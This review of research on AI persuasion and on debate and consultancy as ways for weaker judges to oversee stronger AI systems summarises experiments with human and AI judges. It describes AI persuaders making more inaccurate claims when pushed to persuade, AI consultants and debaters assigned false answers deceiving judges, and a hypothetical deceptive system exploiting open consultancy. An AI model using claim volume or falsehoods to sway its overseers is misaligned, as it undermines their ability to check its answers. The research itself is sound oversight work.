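Quiz takers were already right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise. For this reason, Liu, Salvi and colleagues caution against concluding from these figures that people were easier to persuade of wrong answers than right ones. Claude eliminated about two-fifths of the errors when it argued for the right answer and turned about a fifth of the correct answers into errors when it argued for the wrong one. In these relative terms, Claude was more persuasive when it argued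 for the right answer, probably in part because some quiz takers knew the answer and kept to it.

Quiz takers also became warier with experience. Their willingness to follow Claude toward wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their willingness to follow it toward right answers didn't change significantly. They also became less willing to follow it toward wrong answers after confidently rejecting one. The researchers didn't plan these analyses in advance, but the pattern makes sense, since catching an adviser in one mistake is a reason to doubt its next argument. But people can only learn this way if they can recognise some of the mistakes themselves, and scalable oversight is meant for questions where they often can't.

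### More claims, less accuracy

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes an AI persuader effective. They had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political positions. They randomly assigned the models persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving plenty of facts and evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

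The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual helped only slightly.

When the models supplied more facts, they also made more errors. An automated fact-check rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's rating from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

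Selecting replies for persuasiveness also reduced accuracy. In one experiment, open-source models generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. It can stand in for training and takes less compute. Selection made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for inaccuracy.

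Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims and did not add to the persuasion. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, since the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Most of the positions in this study were political opinions, so it can't show whether people are as easily persuaded of a false conclusion as of a true one. Its evidence is about the claims a persuader makes while arguing for a position. The same is true of its successor.

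### Faster than champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The strongest of these people were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash bonuses. The debaters and the AI systems talked separately to members of the public about British policy questions, rather than debating each other, and the researchers compared how far attitudes moved.

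The AI systems moved attitudes 6.0 percentage points further than the debaters did. In the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI system, read its instructions and saw what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points, although the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

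The AI systems no longer did better than the coached debaters once the researchers held the AI replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Before that, the AI systems had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With the limits, the number of checkable claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

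Claim counts also explained differences among the human persuaders. Across 13 groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims contributed too. The evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion is strong but incomplete, because the researchers restricted length and speed together and didn't vary the number of claims separately. They also don't know whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims raise the chance that one will be convincing, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

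The quiz study suggests a different explanation. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was partly associated with words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", and the number of words mattered less once the analysis accounted for these. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than people did, and that adjusting for confident language didn't shrink the AI systems' advantage. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Claude wrote about 70 words per quiz question, which left little room for the dozens of claims that fit into a policy discussion.

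Listeners were poor at spotting the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, adds that it is hard to get people's attention outside experiments. Both points are reassuring about elections but less so about oversight, because the judge's job is to read the arguments and the verdict comes immediately afterwards.

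### What a listener's agreement is worth

The quiz's accuracy figures show that a supervisor could conclude little from a lone persuader winning someone over. If Claude argued for the right answer on 100 questions and the wrong answer on another 100, quiz takers would agree with it on about 127 of the 200 and be right on 82 of those, or 65%. They would be right on about three-quarters of the 73 questions where they rejected its advice. Answers that agreed with Claude were less likely to be right than answers quiz takers gave alone.

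If Claude had argued for the right answer nine times in ten, and people had responded in the same way, about 94% of the answers they agreed with would have been right. Nearly all of that improvement would come from Claude's honesty rather than the listener's judgement. The results of Costello and colleagues are consistent with this, since truth had its clearest advantage in average belief when a model followed an instruction to be accurate or declined to promote the theory at all.

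Listeners had some protection when they already knew the answer or had previously caught the persuader saying something false. Otherwise they had trouble telling which claims were false, and a persuader could produce dozens of claims in a few minutes. An informed opponent could point out the false ones, but the listener would then have to assess two persuaders.

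## How far do results with one speaker carry over to a debate with two?

Compared with a one-sided persuasion study, a debate adds a second speaker, gives the listener a different task and often different evidence, and gives the speakers different reasons to be careful. Consultancy has features of both designs.

| | One-sided persuasion study | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can answer the speaker | The listener | The judge, who may ask questions | An opponent, usually of similar ability |
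| What the listener provides | Usually a rating of agreement before and after | A verdict on a fixed question | A verdict on a fixed question |
| What the speaker tries to achieve | A large shift in belief | The judge's agreement | A win over the opponent |
| Evidence | Mostly what the speaker asserts and the listener already knows | Often a text that only the consultant can see | Often a text that both debaters can see |
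| Time | Usually one short conversation | A set number of turns | A set number of turns, divided between two sides |
| Whether experimenters know the right answer | Usually for quizzes and conspiracy theories, rarely for political opinions | Usually | Usually |

In real oversight, nobody would know the right answer beforehand.

### What an opponent changes

In a study with one speaker, only the listener can argue back, and listeners may not argue much. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the participant started with. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.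 In pilot studies, many participants described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

Part of AI's persuasive effect may therefore come from listeners not arguing back, and in a debate the other speaker would supply counterarguments. Tomaino's studies don't show whether people who don't argue back themselves would consider someone else's counterargument. Knowing that the speaker is a machine may not help them either, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that AI labels make messages less persuasive.

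An opponent also changes which arguments are worth making. A lone persuader risks little by adding a doubtful claim to dozens of others, but in a debate the opponent can use its next turn to attack that claim. A dishonest debater might respond by making fewer false claims, or by choosing the ones that take longest to disprove. The same AI system could therefore argue quite differently in a debate than in a persuasion study.

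The effect of persuasion also depends on the listener's task. A 13-point rise in confidence leaves someone who started at 30 out of 100 still rejecting the claim, but leads someone who started at 45 to accept it. A debate judge also has to compare two cases, and may find both impressive. Incentives differ even among one-sided studies. The quiz takers in the previous section earned money for correct answers, but people rating a political opinion had no correct answer to aim for.

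The difficulty of getting people's attention outside experiments matters little in oversight by debate, because the judge has to read the arguments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, suspects that experiments also make persuasion easier because participants hold their beliefs weakly and trust the AI by default. Judges may differ in both respects. Some will be experts with firm views, and when two debaters defend incompatible answers, the judge knows that at least one answer is wrong.

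### An illustration in odds

The numbers in this example are invented. A large panel of similar judges votes on a question with one true answer and one false one. Before hearing any arguments, they split evenly, so the odds of a vote for either answer are 1:1. A lone speaker multiplies the odds for its answer by 3, whether that answer is true or false, so three-quarters of the panel votes for it.

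In a consultancy with randomly assigned sides, 75% of the votes are correct when the consultant defends the true answer and 25% when it defends the false one, so average accuracy is 50%. If two debaters present both cases and their arguments cancel out, the odds return to 1:1 and accuracy is again 50%.

Suppose that rebuttal cuts the false case's factor from 3 to 1.5 and leaves the true case's factor at 3. The odds for the true answer become 3:1.5, or 2:1, so about 67% of the votes are correct. If an experimenter instead asked one judge for a probability and counted anything above 50% for the true answer as correct, a judge who always gave it 67% would have perfect accuracy.

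Rebuttal can hurt the true case too. If both factors fall to 1.5, accuracy goes back to 50%. If the dishonest debater is better at attacking, so that only the true case's factor falls to 1.5, accuracy drops to 33%.

More generally, let *T* and *F* be the factors for the true and false cases when each speaker is alone. Let *t* and *f* be the fraction of each factor that remains after the other side has replied. Starting from even odds, the odds for the true answer after the debate are

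(*T* × *t*) / (*F* × *f*).

One-sided studies can estimate *T* and *F*, but they can't measure *t* or *f* because nobody replies.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz allows a rough estimate of *T* and *F* for real AI systems. Converting its accuracy figures into odds gives a factor of about 2.0 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and 1.9 when it argued for the wrong one. If both cases were presented without effective rebuttal, accuracy would be about 71%, close to the 70% people achieved alone. For DeepSeek v3, the factors are about 1.7 and 2.2, and accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%. To return it to 75%, rebuttal would have to reduce the false case's factor by about a quarter without weakening the true case. These estimates are crude because they treat all quiz takers as alike and assume that the effects of two opposing speakers multiply.

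### Why consultancy is the bridge

Persuasion studies and debates differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to isolate the effect of the opponent. In consultancy, there is still only one speaker, but the judge answers the same kind of question and gives the same kind of verdict as in a debate. Researchers can then add an opponent and measure how the judge's accuracy changes.

The danger of a skilled lone speaker seems to carry over from persuasion studies to consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

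The comparison between consultancy and debate is hard to interpret. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) objects that consultancy with assigned sides is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the same criticism in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Beating this baseline may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time, and a debate could do that without either debater rebutting anything.

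In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) measured how much of debate's advantage comes from just hearing both sides. Their AI debaters and consultants argued about short stories that the AI judge couldn't read. Besides ordinary consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, they tested two versions that presented both cases without letting either side reply.

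| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for a randomly assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases and the debaters' replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points by which debate beat single consultancy therefore appeared without any replies. The other two may come from training rather than replies, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

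Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't refuting each other effectively or the judge wasn't benefiting from the refutations. The speakers were small models with 8 billion parameters, so more capable debaters might do better. On coding and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique provided most of debate's benefit and that further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The critic in those experiments had seen the answer it was criticizing, unlike the second speaker in a double consultancy.

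### Letting the consultant choose

Roger's remedy is open consultancy. He would train the system in three steps.

1. The system picks an answer.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A judge who knows less estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and this estimate becomes the system's reward.

After training, the designers take whichever answer the system picks, without asking the judge again. Roger argues that this can work even with a system disposed to deceive them. Let *c*ₜ be how convincing the system can make the true answer and *c*ₓ how convincing it can make the false one. If the system can estimate both values accurately and training has made it maximise its reward, it will pick the true answer whenever *c*ₜ is greater than *c*ₓ, however small the difference.

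Suppose a lone speaker in the invented example multiplies the odds of the answer it defends by 3 if that answer is true and by 2 if it is false. Consultancy with assigned sides then gives 54% accuracy, and a debate without effective rebuttal gives 60%. A fully trained open consultant is right every time because it has learned which answer earns more votes on average, whereas each debate depends on one noisy verdict. Roger notes that debate can gain a similar advantage if designers ask a trained system to predict the winner and use that prediction as the answer.

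Open consultancy is fragile for the same reason. If the false answer is more convincing, the trained system picks it every time. If the two answers are equally convincing, the reward doesn't favor the truth, so a deceptive system is free to choose the false one. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth when the AI was free to lie, which is a direct warning about open consultancy. Roger says that debate would also fail if AI systems could argue equally well for right and wrong answers, but that depends on whether the answers are still equally convincing after the replies.

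A commenter on Roger's post argues that convincingness depends on the procedure. The commenter could write one plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one if they read it alone. A judge who saw both would have to choose between them. Roger agrees that such interactions between arguments are often important, but says it is an empirical question when they start to matter and for which tasks.

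Another commenter, who had used the 50:50 assignment in experiments, defends it as a way to measure how much useful information a judge gains. With an open consultant that is usually right, a judge can score well by deferring to it. The commenter thinks open consultancy should instead be compared with a debate where the system also chooses its answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* includes a similar comparison, in which judges were convinced by the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

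Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure how much more reward a system gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one, so they don't have to decide how often the consultant should be right. Their "agent score difference" is log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₓ, where *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*ₓ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that. If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. This is positive, so the system gets more reward for honesty, even though the judge would usually believe the lie.

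They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with a weak AI judge, using a different scoring formula with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4, a single written argument scored 1.2, and consultancy with questions from the judge scored only about 0.3. The judge's questions were evidently a poor substitute for an opponent. But the consultants also had different instructions from the other speakers, so the questioning may not explain the whole drop.

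### Which conclusions carry over

One-sided studies are good evidence about any stage of oversight where a person hears from only one AI system, including when a user receives an answer from a debate-trained system without seeing a debate. They can also identify possible weaknesses in judges, such as being impressed by a large number of claims, which researchers can then test with an opponent present. And they give designers good reason not to assume that the side arguing for the truth will start with an advantage.

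Results with one speaker don't show that a liar who persuades people alone would also win a debate. Researchers also can't convert a shift on an attitude scale into a win rate, because the win rate depends on where each judge started and how well the other side argued.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that the link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy doesn't mean false claims persuade better than true ones. If the errors are only a by-product of making so many claims, an honest debater who made fewer might be somewhat less persuasive, but the opponent's claims wouldn't be more persuasive for being false.

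The correction experiments by Costello and colleagues don't settle the question in debate's favour either, because the first chatbot couldn't reply. To measure the effect of rebuttal in a debate, experimenters would need to show similar judges the same true and false cases with and without replies from both sides.

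## Do human judges find the truth when both sides argue?

Human judges have usually been more accurate after a debate than after consultancy with assigned sides. In the main experiments, judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their accuracy after a debate ranged from 58% to 84%. The experiments differed in what the debaters could show the judges, how well they argued and what the judges believed beforehand.

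### Early debates about hidden texts

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and a follow-up that year found the same for two-turn debates on such questions. Carro and colleagues describe both experiments as short debates without full access to the information.

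A year later, Michael and colleagues drew questions from the same collection, QuALITY, and got a better result with debates in which the judge could question the debaters and prolong the exchange. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge verified quotations. The researchers chose questions that most readers had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 belonged to New York University's debate team.

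Judges stated a probability for each answer as the debate went on and decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped immediately would score −1.

| Speakers | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
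| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human speakers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. But the comparison wasn't fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and didn't develop the consultancy procedure until June, and the group of debaters changed over time.

Human debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and they revealed less of the story. Judges averaged −0.89 on the scoring rule after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. By that measure, judges would have done better answering 50% at the start than questioning a human consultant who might be lying.

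Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving judges. They were right in 87% of sessions where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% where it defended the right one, perhaps because its poor arguments for wrong answers revealed which side it was defending. This helps explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued.

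### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Each procedure had only about 25 such sessions, and one session could have several causes.

| Cause of the error | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest speaker left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest speaker | 38% | 20% |
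| The dishonest speaker played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

Nearly half of the wrong verdicts in debates involved evidence that the honest debater had but didn't use. These were failures of skill, so they don't count against the version of the central claim that assumes both debaters play optimally. Designers could also prevent some of the judges' errors, for instance by requiring at least two rounds so that each side can answer the other's opening.

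The same review can't show how often the dishonest debater missed a winning lie. To find out, researchers would have to invent other lies and guess whether the judge would have believed them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' 84% accuracy may partly reflect dishonest debaters' mistakes, which stronger debaters might avoid.

Few of the judges' errors came from the debaters' style. More came from false intuitions, which are harder to deal with because the honest debater has to change what the judge already believes. Such beliefs had little chance to affect this experiment, since the stories were fictional and judges' initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55% in nine out of ten debates.

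### Judges who start with an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges with firmer views in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters in the debate sessions and the consultant in the consultancy sessions, and had reference sources to cite. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

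| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges' final answers were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups gained about seven points from debate relative to their own first answers. The difference between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because they did so badly with a consultant. When a consultant wrongly contradicted mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, only 39.5% of them kept it.

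The sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as the mainstream group's, so their general views had hardly affected how they judged the specific claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of debate against false beliefs than the division into groups suggests. Comparing judges by their first answers is more informative. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a correct first answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Among those equally confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, though this second difference could be chance.

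Debate's advantage among confident judges thus came more from helping them keep right answers than from correcting wrong ones. That is less useful for oversight, where judges will often not have the right answer to begin with. Rahman and colleagues also used climate claims, but only with AI judges.

### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

A supervisor's opinion can also come from the AI system under review. *Confirmation bias*, a paper by Modulo Research and collaborators presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the preliminary experiment, 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question a chatbot whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Half first read an argument for each possible answer, which amounted to a one-turn debate.

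People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to establish a benefit. Neither group was more accurate than the chatbot alone. The arguments did seem to help when the chatbot was wrong, since their readers reached the right answer more often in those cases, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The same readers also gave worse probability estimates overall, by a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

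The main experiment didn't include a debate. Its 106 participants first estimated which of two answers was right, then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have given 75%.

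After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. They were biased towards the AI's answer rather than their own first opinion. In a debate, a judge who knows which answer the AI system prefers might favour that side in the same way.

The paper also reports that its researchers knew of no public test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant. The studies by Michael and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues don't qualify, because both teams assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time.

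### Debates without hidden evidence

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could help people when the debaters had no text to quote from. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that the researchers expected to be unfamiliar. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

The researchers first asked participants a general question, such as whether they believed anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then offered two specific claims. Here, the true claim was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. In the debate, the honest side cited Concorde's commercial service, and its opponent replied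 that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't work. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no way to check which side was right.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate and answered the same question before and after it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The groups started ten points apart, so these changes are hard to compare. The difference of about nine points in final accuracy could be chance in groups of this size. The 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either, since 92 people guessing at random between two answers would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

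The individual answers suggest that debate did more than unsettle people and send them back towards chance. A return to chance would also have raised accuracy, because the debate group started below 50%.

| | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

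Consultants moved people toward right and wrong answers about equally, as one would expect if people followed whoever they heard. After a debate, people who had started with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to change it as people who had started with the right one. This difference is better evidence for debate than people's final accuracy, although it is based on 23 changes of mind.

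Accuracy rose most among judges with a false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Among judges with a true general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own. Starting beliefs mattered much more in this experiment than in Rahman and colleagues', because here the researchers wrote false claims that fitted the false general beliefs.

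Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the claim they had judged beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims. But the improvement could be due to chance, and their comparison with the other debate group is too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than ten points in either direction.

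### The same kind of debate with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge debates on these claims. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of a statistically significant drop. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-source model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second.

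The AI judges already knew many of the facts, and most ended up more accurate than the human judges even when debate didn't help them. The researchers also created judges who started out wrong by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results may partly reflect how the models followed their instructions, which told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong enough reasons.

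### What might explain the differences between experiments

| Experiment | Debaters | Material given to the debaters | Judges' accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Practised people | The story | Near 50% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | Near 50% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 41% | 58% |

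Hidden evidence plausibly explains the high accuracy in the first two rows. A verified quotation gives the judge a fact that neither debater could have invented. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They use this to explain why their AI judges gained less than those of Khan and colleagues (2024), whose debaters had a hidden text, but the explanation also fits the human results.

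Hidden evidence isn't enough by itself to make debate helpful, since Parrish and colleagues found no benefit on questions from the same collection. Their debates had only one or two turns, and Michael and colleagues found that a quarter of wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round. The number of turns may therefore explain part of the difference, but nobody varied it while holding the rest of the experiment constant.

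The effect of debater skill is easiest to assess in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where people and GPT-4 argued about the same kind of story. Judges were six points more accurate in debate, and six points less accurate in consultancy, with the more skilled human speakers than with GPT-4. The persuasiveness version of the central claim predicts this pattern, but the six-point rise in debate could be chance. The human debaters also quoted almost three times as much new material per round as GPT-4, and judges rated them better at answering their opponents. A debater who improved only in eloquence might not help the judge in the same way.

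The two studies also used different kinds of judges. Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters, learned the right answer after every session and competed for the best average score. The more accurate half were right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged. Carro and colleagues' judges came from an online panel, judged a single debate each and couldn't question the debaters. Practice at judging, rather than anything about the debates, may explain some of the gap between 84% and 58%.

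### Better than consultancy but not reliable

Even in the best of these results, judges got about one verdict in six wrong. Some of those errors come from faulty questions, which Michael and colleagues estimate would have limited a perfect judge to about 92.5%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 42% of verdicts favoured the false answer and would have rewarded it in training.

Developers could try to use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' judges were also overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%, but less so after debates than after consultancies. Carro and colleagues found that keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts.

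Judges' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy after a consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single consultant raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

### Whether several judges do better than one

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combined their verdicts into votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in the study.

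Voting can cancel out individual mistakes, but does little about errors that most of the group shares. In groups where most members started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% in other groups. In a separate experiment where people discussed the debate in small groups, accuracy stayed at about 62% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

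Experiments with AI panels suggest that discussion among similar judges can lead them away from the truth. The researchers built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some copies a true general belief and others a false one, and let them discuss the debate. In panels of three, a judge who was alone in holding the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge alone in holding the false belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern was similar in panels of seven.

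Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the central claim. The evidence is tentative, because the difference isn't statistically significant after they correct for the number of tests, and the models may simply have committed more strongly to the false beliefs they were given. The judges also argued with one another rather than listening to two trained opponents. In panels that mixed models and personas, the asymmetry reversed, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so they can't tell which kind of variety helped.

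## Do weaker AI judges find the truth when both sides argue?

Many debate experiments use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used about five million model calls to compare procedures on nine tasks, which would have been impractical with human judges. With AI judges, researchers can also control the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. They can pair strong debaters with a weaker judge and measure how often each model solves the task alone.

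Such experiments are fairly direct evidence about systems in which an AI model judges the debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed for most debates in training. They are weaker evidence about human judges. An AI judge may already know the answer, as many did in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. It may also be biased. In the 2024 experiments, judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they preferred text from related models. No experiment with a weak AI judge can show whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments.

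### Hidden texts and shared information

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tested debate on one set of reading questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* added mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the same model and three weaker ones served as judges. These models are now long out of date, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact scores.

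When the researchers assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy with assigned sides is an easy baseline to beat. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test.

| Judge | Debaters can read a text the judge can't | Everyone sees the same written question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than answering alone | Worse |
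| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | Difference could be chance |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped by supplying missing information, but every judge did best when it could read the text itself. When nothing was hidden, debate could help only by improving the judge's reasoning. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. For these two, the benefit was small or absent. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the models mainly to answer questions, so training them to judge debates might produce better results.

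Telling judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers think this is because weak judges relied on their own poor reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

They also compared open consultancy with open debate, where an opponent had to defend the answer the first debater rejected. The model chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the shared written questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

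Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the first debater is right. As an invented example, suppose an opponent raises a judge's rejection of wrong choices from 20% to 50% but lowers its acceptance of right choices from 95% to 88%. If the first debater is right 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 83%. If the first debater is right 71% of the time, accuracy rises from 73% to 77%. The real results were broadly similar. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, where the model most often chose the right answer. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either procedure.

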